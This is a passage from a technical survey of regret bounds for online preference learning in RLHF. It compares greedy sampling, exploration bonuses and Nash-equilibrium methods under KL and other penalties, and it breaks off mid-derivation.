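A guarantee on the final policy gives a weaker guarantee on regret. A developer could run SE-POPO for n labels and then use the resulting policy for the remaining rounds. The training phase adds at most R_max · n to the regret, and the remaining rounds add about T/√n times a polynomial in R_max. With n = T^(2/3), both parts grow as T^(2/3), and so does the total regret in reward.

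For a finite list of responses and no KL penalty (β = 0), Li and Yan have the stronger result. Their regret bound is of order √T, with a factor that grows as R_max^1.5, so the average gap falls to g after a number of labels proportional to R_max³/g², compared with R_max⁷/g² for SE-POPO. However, their bound also grows as a power of the number of responses, which makes it unusable for text.

### Is a slower rate the price?

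Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate is unavoidable without the exponential factors. They reason that a larger β puts more weight on similarity to the reference, which slows learning. They do not prove a matching lower bound, and they leave open whether T^((β+1)/(β+2)) is the best possible rate.

The reasoning is unconvincing for large β. As β grows, the exponent approaches 1, but the problem becomes easier because the reference policy is already close to optimal, with a shortfall of at most R_max²/(8β). With R_max = 1 and β = 100, the exponent is 0.99, yet always using the reference policy loses at most 0.00125 per round.

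Faster rates are also available when the exponential factor is small. Wang and colleagues prove a Bradley-Terry regret bound for greedy sampling of order

η · e^(2η) · log T · log( N_𝓡 · T/δ ),

where η = 1/β and N_𝓡 is the covering number of the reward class. The factor η · e^(2η) is 7.4 at β = 1 and 4.9 billion at β = 0.1. It also appears in the earlier analysis by Wu and colleagues. At β = 1 there is thus little reason to accept regret of order T^0.67 to remove the exponential, whereas at β = 0.1 the trade-off that Li and Yan describe is real for the bounds known so far.

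Later work has mostly addressed reward without the KL penalty. DEPO updates its second sampler at intervals, much as SE-POPO does, but its regret bound is again exponential in the reward scale. This is because Zhang and colleagues derive their uncertainty width from the smallest slope the sigmoid could have on any pair. A better sampler therefore doesn't remove the exponential dependence if the proof still uses this worst-case slope for every comparison.

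Research on logistic bandits, where the learner observes yes-or-no outcomes instead of comparisons, had already improved such bounds by using the slope at the observed outcomes. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) extends this idea to comparisons and general reward classes, using a version of the eluder dimension that accounts for the local slope. The resulting regret bound avoids the unfavourable dependence on the inverse of the smallest slope, which is about 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5. Ben Yahmed et al. conclude that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly.

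*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) bounds the cumulative reward regret of both compared responses, using different rules to select them. Counting both responses suits the problem because two good responses also make a close and informative comparison. Both results concern only reward regret, so the conjecture remains open for β > 0.

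## When does KL regularisation make an exploration bonus unnecessary?

If β is large compared with the reward range, the KL penalty keeps every candidate policy close to the reference policy, so sampling already covers the relevant responses. Greedy sampling, which follows the optimal policy for the current reward estimate and adds no bonus, then has regret of order log T with a moderate constant. The bound also holds for small β, but its constant is exponential in η = 1/β. Rewards in this section lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. For other reward ranges, R_max/β replaces η.

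### Why regret can grow as log T

Because the regularised objective is flat at its maximum, the shortfall depends on the square of the reward error, as noted earlier. To find the exact shortfall, let Δ be the estimated reward minus the true reward, and consider the rewards r + γΔ as γ goes from 0 to 1. Let π_γ be the optimal policy for each of these, Z_γ its normalising sum and E_γ the average over its responses. For a single prompt, the formula for the optimal policy gives

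J(π⋆) − J(π_γ) = β log Z_0 − β log Z_γ + γ · E_γ[Δ].

Now differentiate with respect to γ. The derivative of β log Z_γ is E_γ[Δ], which cancels against part of the last term. The derivative of E_γ[Δ] is η times the variance of Δ under π_γ. What remains is γη · Var_γ(Δ), so the shortfall of the learner's policy π_1 is

J(π⋆) − J(π_1) = η · ∫₀¹ γ · Var_γ(Δ) dγ.

Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy gives each half the time, and η = 1. An error of 0.1 in the estimated reward difference then adds 0.00125 to the regret, and an error of 0.05 adds 0.0003. Without the KL penalty, the learner would always give the response with the higher estimate, so an error of 0.1 could add almost 0.1 if the other response were better by that much.

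After t labels, the squared error is typically of order 1/t, which sums to about log T over t = 1 to T. The error itself is of order 1/√t, which sums to order √T. Zhao and colleagues explain that earlier analyses, including that of Xiong and colleagues, obtained √T because they dropped the term β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t), the amount by which the current policy outscores π⋆ under the learner's own reward estimate. XPO's proof also sums prediction errors instead of their squares.

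### How a bonus keeps the constant small

The variance in the formula is an average over responses from π_γ, but the learner collects data from the policies it runs. If π_γ favours a response that those policies rarely produce, the data may not correct the error for that response.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem with a bonus. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, fits observed numerical rewards by least squares and adds an uncertainty width to the estimate for each response. With high probability, this optimistic estimate is never below the true reward, so Δ, now measured from the optimistic estimate, is never negative. The derivative of E_γ[Δ²] with respect to γ is η times the covariance of Δ² and Δ, which can't be negative when Δ ≥ 0. The average squared error is therefore largest at γ = 1, which gives the policy the algorithm runs.

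Each round's shortfall is then at most 4η times the average squared width under the current policy. The eluder dimension d, in a version that adds up squared widths capped at 1, limits the total. This gives

Reg(T) ≤ C · η · d · log( N_𝓡 · T/δ ),

where C is a constant and N_𝓡 the number of candidate reward functions. For linear rewards, d itself grows only logarithmically with T. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the first logarithmic regret bound for the problem. They also extend it to tasks with H steps and random transitions, at the cost of a factor H² and a stronger assumption on the function class.

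The bound is linear in η, so optimism removes any exponential dependence on 1/β. However, the learner must compute a width for every response, and d can be very large for a neural network.

### A greedy bound without the eluder dimension

In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that greedy sampling also has logarithmic regret, even when the learner sees only Bradley-Terry labels. In each round, annotators compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The algorithm then refits the reward by minimising log loss and switches to the optimal policy for that reward.

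Their proof replaces optimism with the limit on density ratios given earlier, which keeps an optimal policy for rewards between 0 and 1 within a factor e^η of the reference. The error under π_γ therefore can't be much larger than the error under the current policy. This step introduces an exponential factor into the bound, which still contains the eluder dimension.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues removed the eluder dimension with a three-step proof that compares π_γ with all earlier policies instead of the current one.

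**Regret is at most η times a squared error.** Let S_t be the mean squared error of the estimate in round t on the reward difference between a response from π_γ and one from the reference, for the worst γ. The variance of Δ is at most its mean squared distance from any constant. Taking that constant to be the average of Δ over reference responses, and applying Jensen's inequality, gives Var_γ(Δ) ≤ S_t. The shortfall is therefore at most η · S_t. (The integral above even gives half of this.)

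**Past labels control that error.** The greedy estimate minimises the log loss, so its excess loss is at most zero. By the inequality for log loss proved earlier, its accumulated squared error in win probability is at most of order log(N_𝓡T/δ). Reward differences lie between −1 and 1, where the slope of the sigmoid is at least 0.197, so the same holds for errors in reward, with a larger constant. These errors concern pairs from earlier policies π_i. Since π_γ and π_i are both within a factor e^η of the reference, π_γ gives no response more than e^(2η) times its probability under π_i. S_t is therefore at most e^(2η) times the squared error on the pairs of any earlier round, and averaging over the t − 1 earlier rounds gives

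S_t ≤ C · e^(2η) · log( N_𝓡T/δ ) / (t − 1).

**The errors add up to a logarithm.** The sum of 1/(t − 1) from round 2 to round T is at most 1 + log T, and the first round adds at most 4η. With another constant C,

Reg(T) ≤ C · η · e^(2η) · log T · log( N_𝓡T/δ ).

The eluder dimension is unnecessary because the earlier data already cover any response the learner might favour. Every earlier policy sampled each response with at least e^(−2η) times the probability that the new policy gives it.

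This argument does not rely on the policy improving. If both labelled responses came from the reference policy in every round, the density ratio would be at most e^η, and the factor in the bound would fall from η · e^(2η) to η · e^η. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that samples from the current policy are more useful than offline data. The randomness of the reference policy provides all the exploration the proof requires.

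### Greedy sampling compared with a bonus

For Bradley-Terry labels, Wang and colleagues compare greedy sampling with an algorithm they call BT-UCB. It adds nothing to the reward estimate and follows the same greedy policy for the first response. The second response is the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

min( ηd, √(dT) ).

The proof has no density ratio and hence no exponential factor. By Hoeffding's lemma, the shortfall is at most η/8 times the squared range of Δ over all responses. If that range is still large after the labels collected so far, some comparison with the first response is still very uncertain, and the algorithm collects that comparison next. Only the first response counts towards regret, so poor second responses do not increase it. For text, however, finding the most uncertain response would require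 searching every possible string.

The next table compares the two bounds for T = 10,000 and d = 1,000, leaving out constants and the factors that depend on N_𝓡 and δ.

| η | β | Greedy bound, η · e^(2η) · log T | Bonus bound, min(ηd, √(dT)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 68 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1,006 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 11,100 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 45 billion | 3,162 |

The bounds cross at about η = 2.3. As long as ηd is the smaller of the two bonus bounds, multiplying the eluder dimension by 1,000 raises the crossing point by only about 3.5. At the common default of β = 0.1, the bound for greedy sampling is much larger here, even with a reward range of 1.

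These figures show how the bounds scale and do not predict regret. At η = 1, a learner that always uses the reference policy loses at most 0.125 per round. With 1,000 candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and the constants from the proof, the greedy bound stays above that loss for roughly the first 11 million rounds. The bonus bound is also uninformative at T = 10,000.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small simulation with numerical rewards, three contexts (the counterpart of prompts), three actions and five candidate reward functions. They compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB, which uses an exploration bonus, over 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate η. At large η, KL-UCB had lower regret because greedy sampling could stay concentrated on a poor action.

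This agrees with the theory in direction but probably not in detail. With only nine context-action pairs, the eluder dimension is at most about 70, so the bounds, ignoring constants, would favour the bonus from about η = 1.

In an earlier simulation by Wu and colleagues, however, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than two versions with a bonus, at η = 1 with six actions and Bradley-Terry labels. The size of the bonus may explain why the results differ. Wu and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty width by 0.3 or 0.5, whereas the formula in Wang and colleagues' proof would multiply it by about 15 in their test, with δ = 0.05. With a bonus that large, the algorithm can waste many rounds on actions already known to be poor.

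### Why online DPO still fails at small β

Greedy sampling from Bradley-Terry labels is the same algorithm as online DPO when minimisation is exact and the classes match, because the DPO identity turns each reward function into its optimal policy. It therefore has logarithmic regret and, in the two-response example, can go a number of rounds exponential in 1/β without making progress.

The two results are compatible because the constant in the logarithmic bound is also exponential in 1/β. In the example with β = 0.01, online DPO can lose about 50,000 over its first 134,000 rounds. The factor η · e^(2η) is about 7 × 10⁸⁸, so the bound is far larger than this loss. If we ignore other factors, η · e^(2η) · log T falls below √T after about 3,700 rounds at η = 1, but only after about 6 × 10²² rounds at η = 10.

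A better proof could reduce the exponent but not remove the exponential. In a modified example, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and the reference gives A with probability e^(1−η), which is 0.00012 at β = 0.1. The optimal policy gives A 73% of the time, and the reference falls short of it by 0.13. If ties again leave the policy at the reference, there is about a 37% chance that the learner never samples A in its first 4,050 rounds and incurs about 530 in regret.

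For general η, the same calculation gives a loss of about e^η/(4η). The factor in any bound for greedy sampling must therefore grow at least as fast as e^η, up to powers of η, compared with e^(2η) in the theorem. The upper bound for sampling only from the reference is of order η · e^η, which is close to this lower limit.

### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that greedy alignment has regret that stays below a constant however large T becomes. But this result uses a different measure, which Kang calls temperature-zero regret. It is the reward lost by giving the response that the fitted reward ranks highest instead of the truly best response:

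E[ r(x, best response) − r(x, top-ranked response) ].

Kang's temperature-zero regret includes no KL penalty and doesn't depend on how often the policy gives each response. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the learner estimates them as 0.5 and 0. The learner ranks them correctly, so the temperature-zero regret is zero. With a uniform reference and η = 1, however, the regularised policy gives the better response 62% of the time instead of the optimal 73%, and its KL-regularised regret is 0.028 per round. Kang's measure therefore suits a reward model that selects among candidate answers, but it doesn't describe the quality of a policy that answers by sampling.

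The theorem has two conditions besides realisability. C1 requires the reward class to be compact, with each reward continuous in the response. C2 requires every reward function in the class to have, for almost every prompt, a unique best response whose reward exceeds that of every other response by at least a fixed margin.

Under these conditions, any reward function with positive temperature-zero regret has an expected log loss that exceeds the true reward's by at least a fixed amount. The probability that such a function still fits the random labels as well as the true reward does falls exponentially with the number of labels, and the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite. By the same argument, with offline data from the reference policy, about log(1/g) labels reduce the expected temperature-zero regret to g.

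The online constant is again exponential in 1/β. Kang draws both responses from the current policy, so the proof must transfer the error of a whole pair to the reference policy, and then squares the resulting factor. If rewards lie within B of their average under the reference policy, the bound contains e^(8ηB). With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at η = 1 and 6 × 10³⁴ at η = 10.

C1 excludes reward classes whose functions have no shared bound, and classes that no finite set of functions can approximate everywhere. Kang shows that common linear and neural classes satisfy C1 when their parameters lie in a closed and bounded set.

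C2 is much more restrictive, although Kang calls the conditions minor and realistic. It excludes prompts with two equally good answers, and for text, the best answer usually has a paraphrase that is about as good. Because C2 applies to every candidate reward function, it also excludes any class that contains a constant one. The policy class in the online DPO example contains the reference policy, whose implied reward is constant, so the theorem doesn't cover that example.

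If a class's parameters vary continuously over a connected set, C2 also forces all its reward functions to agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn. Moving gradually from a reward function that ranks A first to one that ranks B first means passing through a tie, which C2 forbids. The theorem is therefore informative only for classes made of separate pieces, such as a finite list. For a finite list of distinct rewards, ordinary regularised regret is bounded too, because the labels eventually identify the true reward exactly.

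Kang's simulation lies outside the theorem for this reason. The fitted class consists of all 5 × 5 matrices with entries between 0 and 1. Kang acknowledges that this class contains the zero matrix, which ties all six actions. The true reward does have a margin, but Kang had to draw 47 random problems to find one with a gap of at least 0.2 in every context.

In 50 simulated runs of 200 rounds at η = 1, 2 and 3, the temperature-zero regret per round fell almost to zero before round 100. This suggests that greedy sampling can find the best response quickly under weaker conditions than C2, at least when the best action is clearly better than the rest.

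### Penalties other than KL

Logarithmic regret doesn't depend on the KL penalty in particular. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the analysis to penalties of the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[ f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. With u for the probability ratio, f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty, and f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, which reverses its arguments. The theory requires f to have an invertible derivative that is undefined at u = 0. This condition excludes total variation and the pure χ² penalty, (u − 1)², but allows χ² mixed with KL. If h is the inverse of f′, the optimal policy is

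π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · h( η( r(x, y) − λ(x) ) ),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. For KL, h is an exponential function.

Their first sampling scheme is optimistic. Annotators compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and the algorithm adds an uncertainty width to the fitted reward. The regret is at most of order

η · C_f · d · log( N_𝓡T/δ ),

where C_f is the largest value of h′/h. In terms of the probability ratio, h′/h equals 1/(u · f″(u)), which shows how much the penalty matters:

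| Penalty | f(u) | h′/h at probability ratio u | C_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | u log u | 1 | 1 |
| KL mixed with χ² | u log u + (u − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2u) | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | u | The largest probability ratio |

Mixing in χ² improves the bound by at most a factor of three, because every policy has some response with a ratio of at most 1. Forward KL can make the bound far worse. Suppose one response has reward 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, and all others have reward 0. At η = 10, the optimal policy under forward KL gives that response about 90% of the time, so C_f is about 900,000. Wu and colleagues state only that the constant is at least 1 in this case. Regret is still logarithmic in T, but the constant depends on how rare the good responses are under the reference.

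The second scheme avoids computing uncertainty widths. It samples responses in proportion to π_ref · h′, which favours those whose probability would change most if the reward estimate changed. For KL, h′ = h, so the sampling distribution is the current policy. For KL mixed with χ², the sampling distribution is much closer to the reference. A response at 100 times its reference probability gets only 1.5 times as much extra weight as one at its reference probability.

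In slightly under half of the rounds, both responses come from this sampling policy. In the rest, one response comes from a version tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low ones. This concentrates the labels on the parameters to which the objective is most sensitive.

For this scheme, Wu and colleagues prove that the final policy's gap is of order 1/T, with a constant proportional to the number of parameters. This asymptotic result does not bound the regret or give the number of labels at which the 1/T rate begins.

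In their simulations, with ten actions and 25 parameters, the derivative-based scheme did better than the optimistic one, and plain greedy sampling was competitive with both. Gaps were smaller under the mixed penalty than under KL, but each gap is relative to a different objective, so a smaller gap doesn't mean a higher reward.

The asymptotic guarantee also does not rule out the failure seen in online DPO. With a KL penalty and a constant initial reward estimate, the sampling policy and both tilted versions equal the reference policy. In the two-response example, the derivative-based scheme therefore takes just as long as online DPO to draw its first sample of A.

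## What changes when preferences do not come from a single reward?

The Bradley-Terry model gives every response one reward, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 80% of comparisons, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Groups can produce cycles even when each member is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the responses ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

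DPO still returns a policy in such a case, but the policy depends on which pairs the annotators compared. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted rewards imply that A beats C 94% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the resulting policy nearly always answers A, although the annotators would prefer C to A 80% of the time.

It is unclear how often this matters for language models. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite evidence that human choices can be intransitive and note that Bradley-Terry reward models reach an accuracy of only about 70%. The accuracy figure is weak evidence, because even a perfect reward model would predict only 73% of labels if all reward differences were 1. They also used the same Llama 3 8B model and data to train a reward model and a preference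 model, which reads both responses together. The preference model scored 94.8% on reasoning comparisons and the reward model scored 87.8%, but the two were within two points of each other in the other three categories. Reading both responses together could help for reasons unrelated to intransitivity.

### A game instead of a reward

Without a reward, a policy can only be good relative to an opponent. Let P(π beats π′) be the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, averaged over prompts. The regularised game has the value

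J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The first player chooses π to maximise J, and the second chooses π′ to minimise it. Ye and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π⋆ and neither gains by changing it. For a single prompt, the equilibrium satisfies

π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( η · P(y beats π⋆) ).

This is the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with a win rate in place of the reward. The win rate depends on π⋆ itself, so the formula no longer gives π⋆ explicitly and we have to solve for it.

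In the 80% cycle with a uniform reference, the solution gives each response a third of the time. Against that policy, every response wins (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 50% of comparisons, so all three responses have the same exponential factor for any β.

Any policy has J(π, π) = 1/2, because it ties with itself and the penalties cancel. The shortfall of π is therefore 1/2 minus its value against its best response π̃, the opponent that exploits it best. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls over the rounds. Wang and colleagues' 2026 analysis of greedy sampling shows that the shortfall is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π̃). In the reward-based theory, the second argument of the KL divergence was the fixed policy π⋆, but here it changes with π.

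The always-A policy shows why the opponent has to be the best response. At β = 0.1, the best response to always-A answers C 95% of the time, and the shortfall is 0.305. Comparing always-A with the equilibrium policy would not reveal this shortfall, because always-A wins exactly half of those comparisons.

The game also has a different optimal policy from the reward-based objective when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, their win rates against any policy differ by 0.23. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, the equilibrium policy gives the better response 91% of the time, while the reward-based optimum gives it 99.995% of the time. Ye and colleagues note that replacing the win probability with its log-odds would recover the reward-based objective, and say they chose the win probability mostly for historical reasons.

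### Finding the equilibrium

Most cycles are less symmetric. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are about 39%, 13% and 48%. As β approaches zero, they tend to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

In their work on greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues compute the equilibrium by repeatedly inserting the current policy into the right-hand side of the equation. They report convergence in simulations with η up to 3, but the method can fail at smaller β. In the 80% cycle, the policy spirals away from the equilibrium when β is below about 0.17. At β = 0.1, each repetition multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium by about 1.7.

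Mirror descent avoids the problem by taking smaller steps. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, describe an update that is equivalent to

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−sβ) · π_ref(y)^(sβ) · exp( s · P(y beats π_t) ),

where s is the step size. Setting s = 1/β gives back the plain repetition. With a quarter of that step, the distance in the example shrinks by about 13% each time.

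### Learning a preference function

The learner now searches a class 𝒫 of preference functions P(x, y, y′), each satisfying P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) = 1. Realisability means that 𝒫 contains the true function. The eluder dimension changes accordingly. The uncertainty of a pair is the largest value, over any two functions P₁ and P₂ in the class, of

|P₁(x, y, y′) − P₂(x, y, y′)| / √( λ + Σ ( P₁ − P₂ )² on past pairs ),

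with a small constant λ > 0. The eluder dimension d is the largest possible sum over T rounds of the squared uncertainty, capped at 1 per round.

The function class is much larger when preferences don't have to come from a single reward. For 1,000 unrelated responses, a reward function has 999 free parameters, because only differences in reward matter, while a preference function has 499,500, one for each pair. Comparing A with B and B with C no longer helps predict the preference between A and C unless the class links the three preferences. Both d and the logarithm of the class size grow with the number of parameters.

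Learning becomes easier in one respect. The objective is itself a win probability, so the factor exp(R_max) drops out of the bound, as it did for POPO's preference regret.

### The enhancer of Ye and colleagues

Earlier work, including Chen and colleagues (2022), studied general preferences with large function classes but without a KL penalty. In 2023, Munos and colleagues analysed how to compute the equilibrium of the regularised game when the preference function is known. Ye and colleagues gave the first analysis of how many labels it takes to learn that equilibrium when the preference function is unknown. Their online algorithm uses two policies. The main policy is the equilibrium for the preference function that best fits the labels. The second, called the enhancer, is the policy whose comparison with the main policy is most uncertain given past data. Annotators compare m pairs of responses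 from the two policies before each update.

The learner doesn't know the best response to its main policy, so the proof uses the enhancer. The main policy's shortfall is at most the error in its estimated win rate against that best response. The enhancer is the opponent whose comparison with the main policy is most uncertain, so data that make this comparison predictable also limit the error for the best response. The eluder dimension then guarantees that the uncertainty is small in at least one of about 2d iterations.

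For a target gap g, the theorem sets the number of iterations T to about 2d and uses

m = 18T · log( 2T|𝒫|/δ ) / g²

labels in each. Since m is proportional to T, the total grows with d². With d = 10, 1,000 candidate functions, g = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 20 iterations of about 490,000 labels, or 9.8 million altogether.

Finding the enhancer requires a search over all policies, and evaluating each policy requires a search over all preference functions. Neither search has a closed form for a neural network, so Ye and colleagues replace the enhancer with a tournament. The main policy generates four responses, a preference model compares them, and the winner becomes the second response. The tournament favours good responses over uncertain ones. It also makes a response at most four times as probable as it is under the main policy, so it helps little with the very rare responses that cause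 online DPO to fail.

### Greedy sampling and the missing best response

Wu and colleagues remove the enhancer. Their greedy algorithm fits the preference function by log loss, follows its equilibrium policy, and draws the second response from the reference. They prove the first regret bound of order log T for general preferences. The theorem displays a factor e^η, but the proof gives

( η · e^(3η) + η³ · e^(9η) ) · d · log( N_𝒫 · T/δ ),

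where N_𝒫 is the number of preference functions.

The exponent is large because the analysis has to compare two different policies. The learned policy π̂ is the best response to itself under the estimated preferences, but its best response under the true preferences is another policy, π̃, and annotators never see responses sampled from π̃. Wu and colleagues bound the distance between π̂ and π̃ through the policies' normalising sums and convert each average to one under the reference policy, which introduces a factor of e^η or more at several steps.

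In September 2026, Wang and colleagues found a shorter route through the curvature of the KL penalty. Let G be the shortfall of π̂, and let S be the mean squared error of the estimated win probability on pairs with one response from π̂ and one from the reference. Define the distance between π̂ and π̃ by

D² = Σ ( π̂(y) − π̃(y) )² / π_ref(y).

Two inequalities are enough, here for a single prompt.

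1. Because π̂ is an equilibrium under the estimate, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives G ≤ D · √S. An estimation error matters only to the extent that the best response differs from π̂.
2. Because G = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π̃), and neither policy gives a response more than e^η times its reference probability, G ≥ D² / (2η · e^η). A best response far from π̂ pays a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.

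The second inequality gives D ≤ √(2η · e^η · G). Substituting this into the first and dividing by √G yields

G ≤ 2η · e^η · S.

The shortfall is again proportional to a squared error, as in the reward-based theory. The rest follows the earlier argument for greedy sampling. Transferring errors from past policies to the current one costs another e^(2η) and gives regret of order

η · e^(3η) · log T · log( N_𝒫T/δ ),

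without the eluder dimension. Keeping the eluder dimension avoids this transfer and gives η · e^η · d · log( N_𝒫T/δ ), up to a small additional term.

Wang and colleagues also analyse GP-UCB, a version with explicit exploration. It follows the same equilibrium policy but, like BT-UCB, picks the second response by how uncertain its comparison with the first is. Adding a bonus to the estimated win probabilities instead could make P(y, y′) and P(y′, y) sum to more than 1, which would break the symmetry of the game. GP-UCB's regret is of order min( ηd, √(dT) ), up to logarithmic factors, with no exponential factor. It searches over single responses instead of policies, which is simpler than finding the enhancer but still infeasible for text.

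The table compares the bounds for T = 10,000 and d = 1,000, leaving out constants and the factors that depend on N_𝒫 and δ.

| η | β | Greedy, 2025 proof | Greedy, 2026 proof with d | Greedy, 2026 proof without d | GP-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.1 million | 2,700 | 185 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.3 × 10¹¹ | 15,000 | 7,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 60,000 | 224,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁵ | 220 million | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3,162 |

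The greedy bound without d is the smallest only up to η ≈ 1.6, compared with 2.3 for Bradley-Terry labels. The larger class still increases this bound, because log N_𝒫 remains in every column.

Simulations provide little evidence about this comparison so far. In their general-preference simulation, Wu and colleagues again found slightly higher regret for greedy sampling, this time compared with tournaments of one and three candidates. But a tournament with one candidate just draws another response from the current policy, so it involves no deliberate exploration.

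### Bilinear preferences and other penalties

A more structured class can represent cycles with far fewer parameters. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, give each response a vector φ(y) of d features (here d is the number of features) and let preferences depend on

φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′),

where Θ is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that Θᵀ = −Θ, of rank 2r. Swapping the responses reverses the sign. To reproduce the 80% cycle, place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle, let Θ be 1.6 times a quarter-turn rotation, and pass the result through a sigmoid. Two features are enough. With 100 features and r = 1, Θ has 197 free parameters, however many responses there are.

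Lee and colleagues prove that the gap of any greedy policy is at most proportional to the squared estimation error. Their proof uses only skew symmetry and the penalty's strong convexity, so the fast rate does not depend on the penalty being KL. The two inequalities above suggest why, since any strongly convex penalty grows quadratically with the distance to the best response. The regret bound also assumes that the data cover the feature directions, which is one reason Wang and colleagues consider it not directly comparable with theirs.

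### Why XPO's bonus has no direct counterpart

XPO's bonus favours a high optimal value. In the game, the equilibrium value is 1/2 for every preference function, so such a bonus would be constant and have no effect. The DPO identity, which turned the optimal value into a log-probability, also does not apply, because it requires a single reward.

Exploration is still necessary at small β. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, propose INPO, a self-play method that approximates mirror descent by fitting the policy directly to preference pairs. Nan and colleagues construct a problem on which INPO, with n samples per round, keeps a gap above a fixed constant for T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

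4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · exp( 1/(4β) ).

With δ = 1/2, this covers about 33,500 samples at β = 0.02 and 9 billion at β = 0.01. At the usual default of β = 0.1, it covers fewer than two, so the result is uninformative there.

Their alternative, ENPO, removes the exponential dependence on 1/β without fitting a preference model or solving for an equilibrium in each round. It compares responses from earlier policies with those of an explorer, a policy chosen to expose poorly covered parts of the game. Like XPO's loss, ENPO's contains a log-probability term, but it has the opposite effect. It raises the probability of the learner's own recent responses, which stabilises the updates, while exploration comes from the explorer.

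ENPO needs a stronger form of realisability than XPO does. The policy class must contain the equilibrium and, for every policy in the class that is not already close to the equilibrium, the next mirror-descent step from that policy. The algorithm must also estimate how often stored responses beat the current policy, which changes every round. A second version, BENPO, achieves regret of order log T but requires additional optimisation steps that Nan and colleagues treat as oracles.

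## How far do the guarantees reach when a language model is trained?

Xie and colleagues tested XPO by training a language model, but the algorithm they ran differs from the one in their theorem at almost every step. The same is true of a later test by Chen and colleagues, who compared SE-POPO with XPO and DPO.

### The algorithm analysed and the algorithm run

| | XPO in the theorem | Xie and colleagues' test | Chen and colleagues' test |
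|---|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | Exact | Gradient descent, two passes over each batch | Gradient descent |
| Policy updates | One per label | Three | Three |
| Responses compared | One from the current policy, one from the reference | Both from the current policy | Both from the current policy |
| Reference policy | Fixed | Fixed | The latest model, after each update |
| α in the three updates | Given by a formula | 0.00001, 0.000005, 0 | XPO: 0.001, 0.0005, 0. SE-POPO: 0.1, 0.05, 0 |

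The theorem for large batches gives no useful guarantee for so few updates. Its bound contains the term V_max · C_cov / T, where T is now the number of updates. With three updates, V_max = 1 and C_cov = 10, this term is 3.3, however many labels each batch contains. The clipping in the experiment corresponds to V_max = 50, which makes the term at least about 17, since C_cov is never below 1.

The formula for α doesn't help either, because it contains the unknown coverability. With β = 0.1, R_max = 1, V_max = 50, 60,000 labels, the earlier count of 89 billion for log|Π|, and the absolute constant set to 1, the formula gives α ≈ 0.3 if the coverability is 1, and about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ if it equals the general upper bound of e^500.

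The proof uses exact minimisation only once, to guarantee that the XPO loss of π_t is no higher than that of π⋆. If training stops at a policy whose loss exceeds that of π⋆ by e per labelled pair, rescaling the loss as in the proof adds βe/α to the bound on that round's shortfall. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.00001, this is 10,000e, so an excess of 0.0001 per pair adds 1 to the bound. Memorising labels might bring a large network's loss below that of π⋆, but the bound is already uninformative for a class that flexible.

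Replacing the reference model after each update also changes the objective. If the learned reward were the same r each time, three exact updates would multiply the original probabilities by exp(3r/β). The final policy would be optimal for a penalty of β/3 relative to the starting model, so setting β to 0.1 would give an effective value of about 0.033.

### Why the bonus makes the loss non-convex

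Consider log-linear policies, with π_θ(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β). The DPO loss then depends on θ only through the linear quantities ⟨θ, ψ⟩, and it is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The bonus for a response ỹ is

α log π_θ(ỹ) = (α/β) · ⟨θ, φ(ỹ)⟩ − α log Z_θ + constant,

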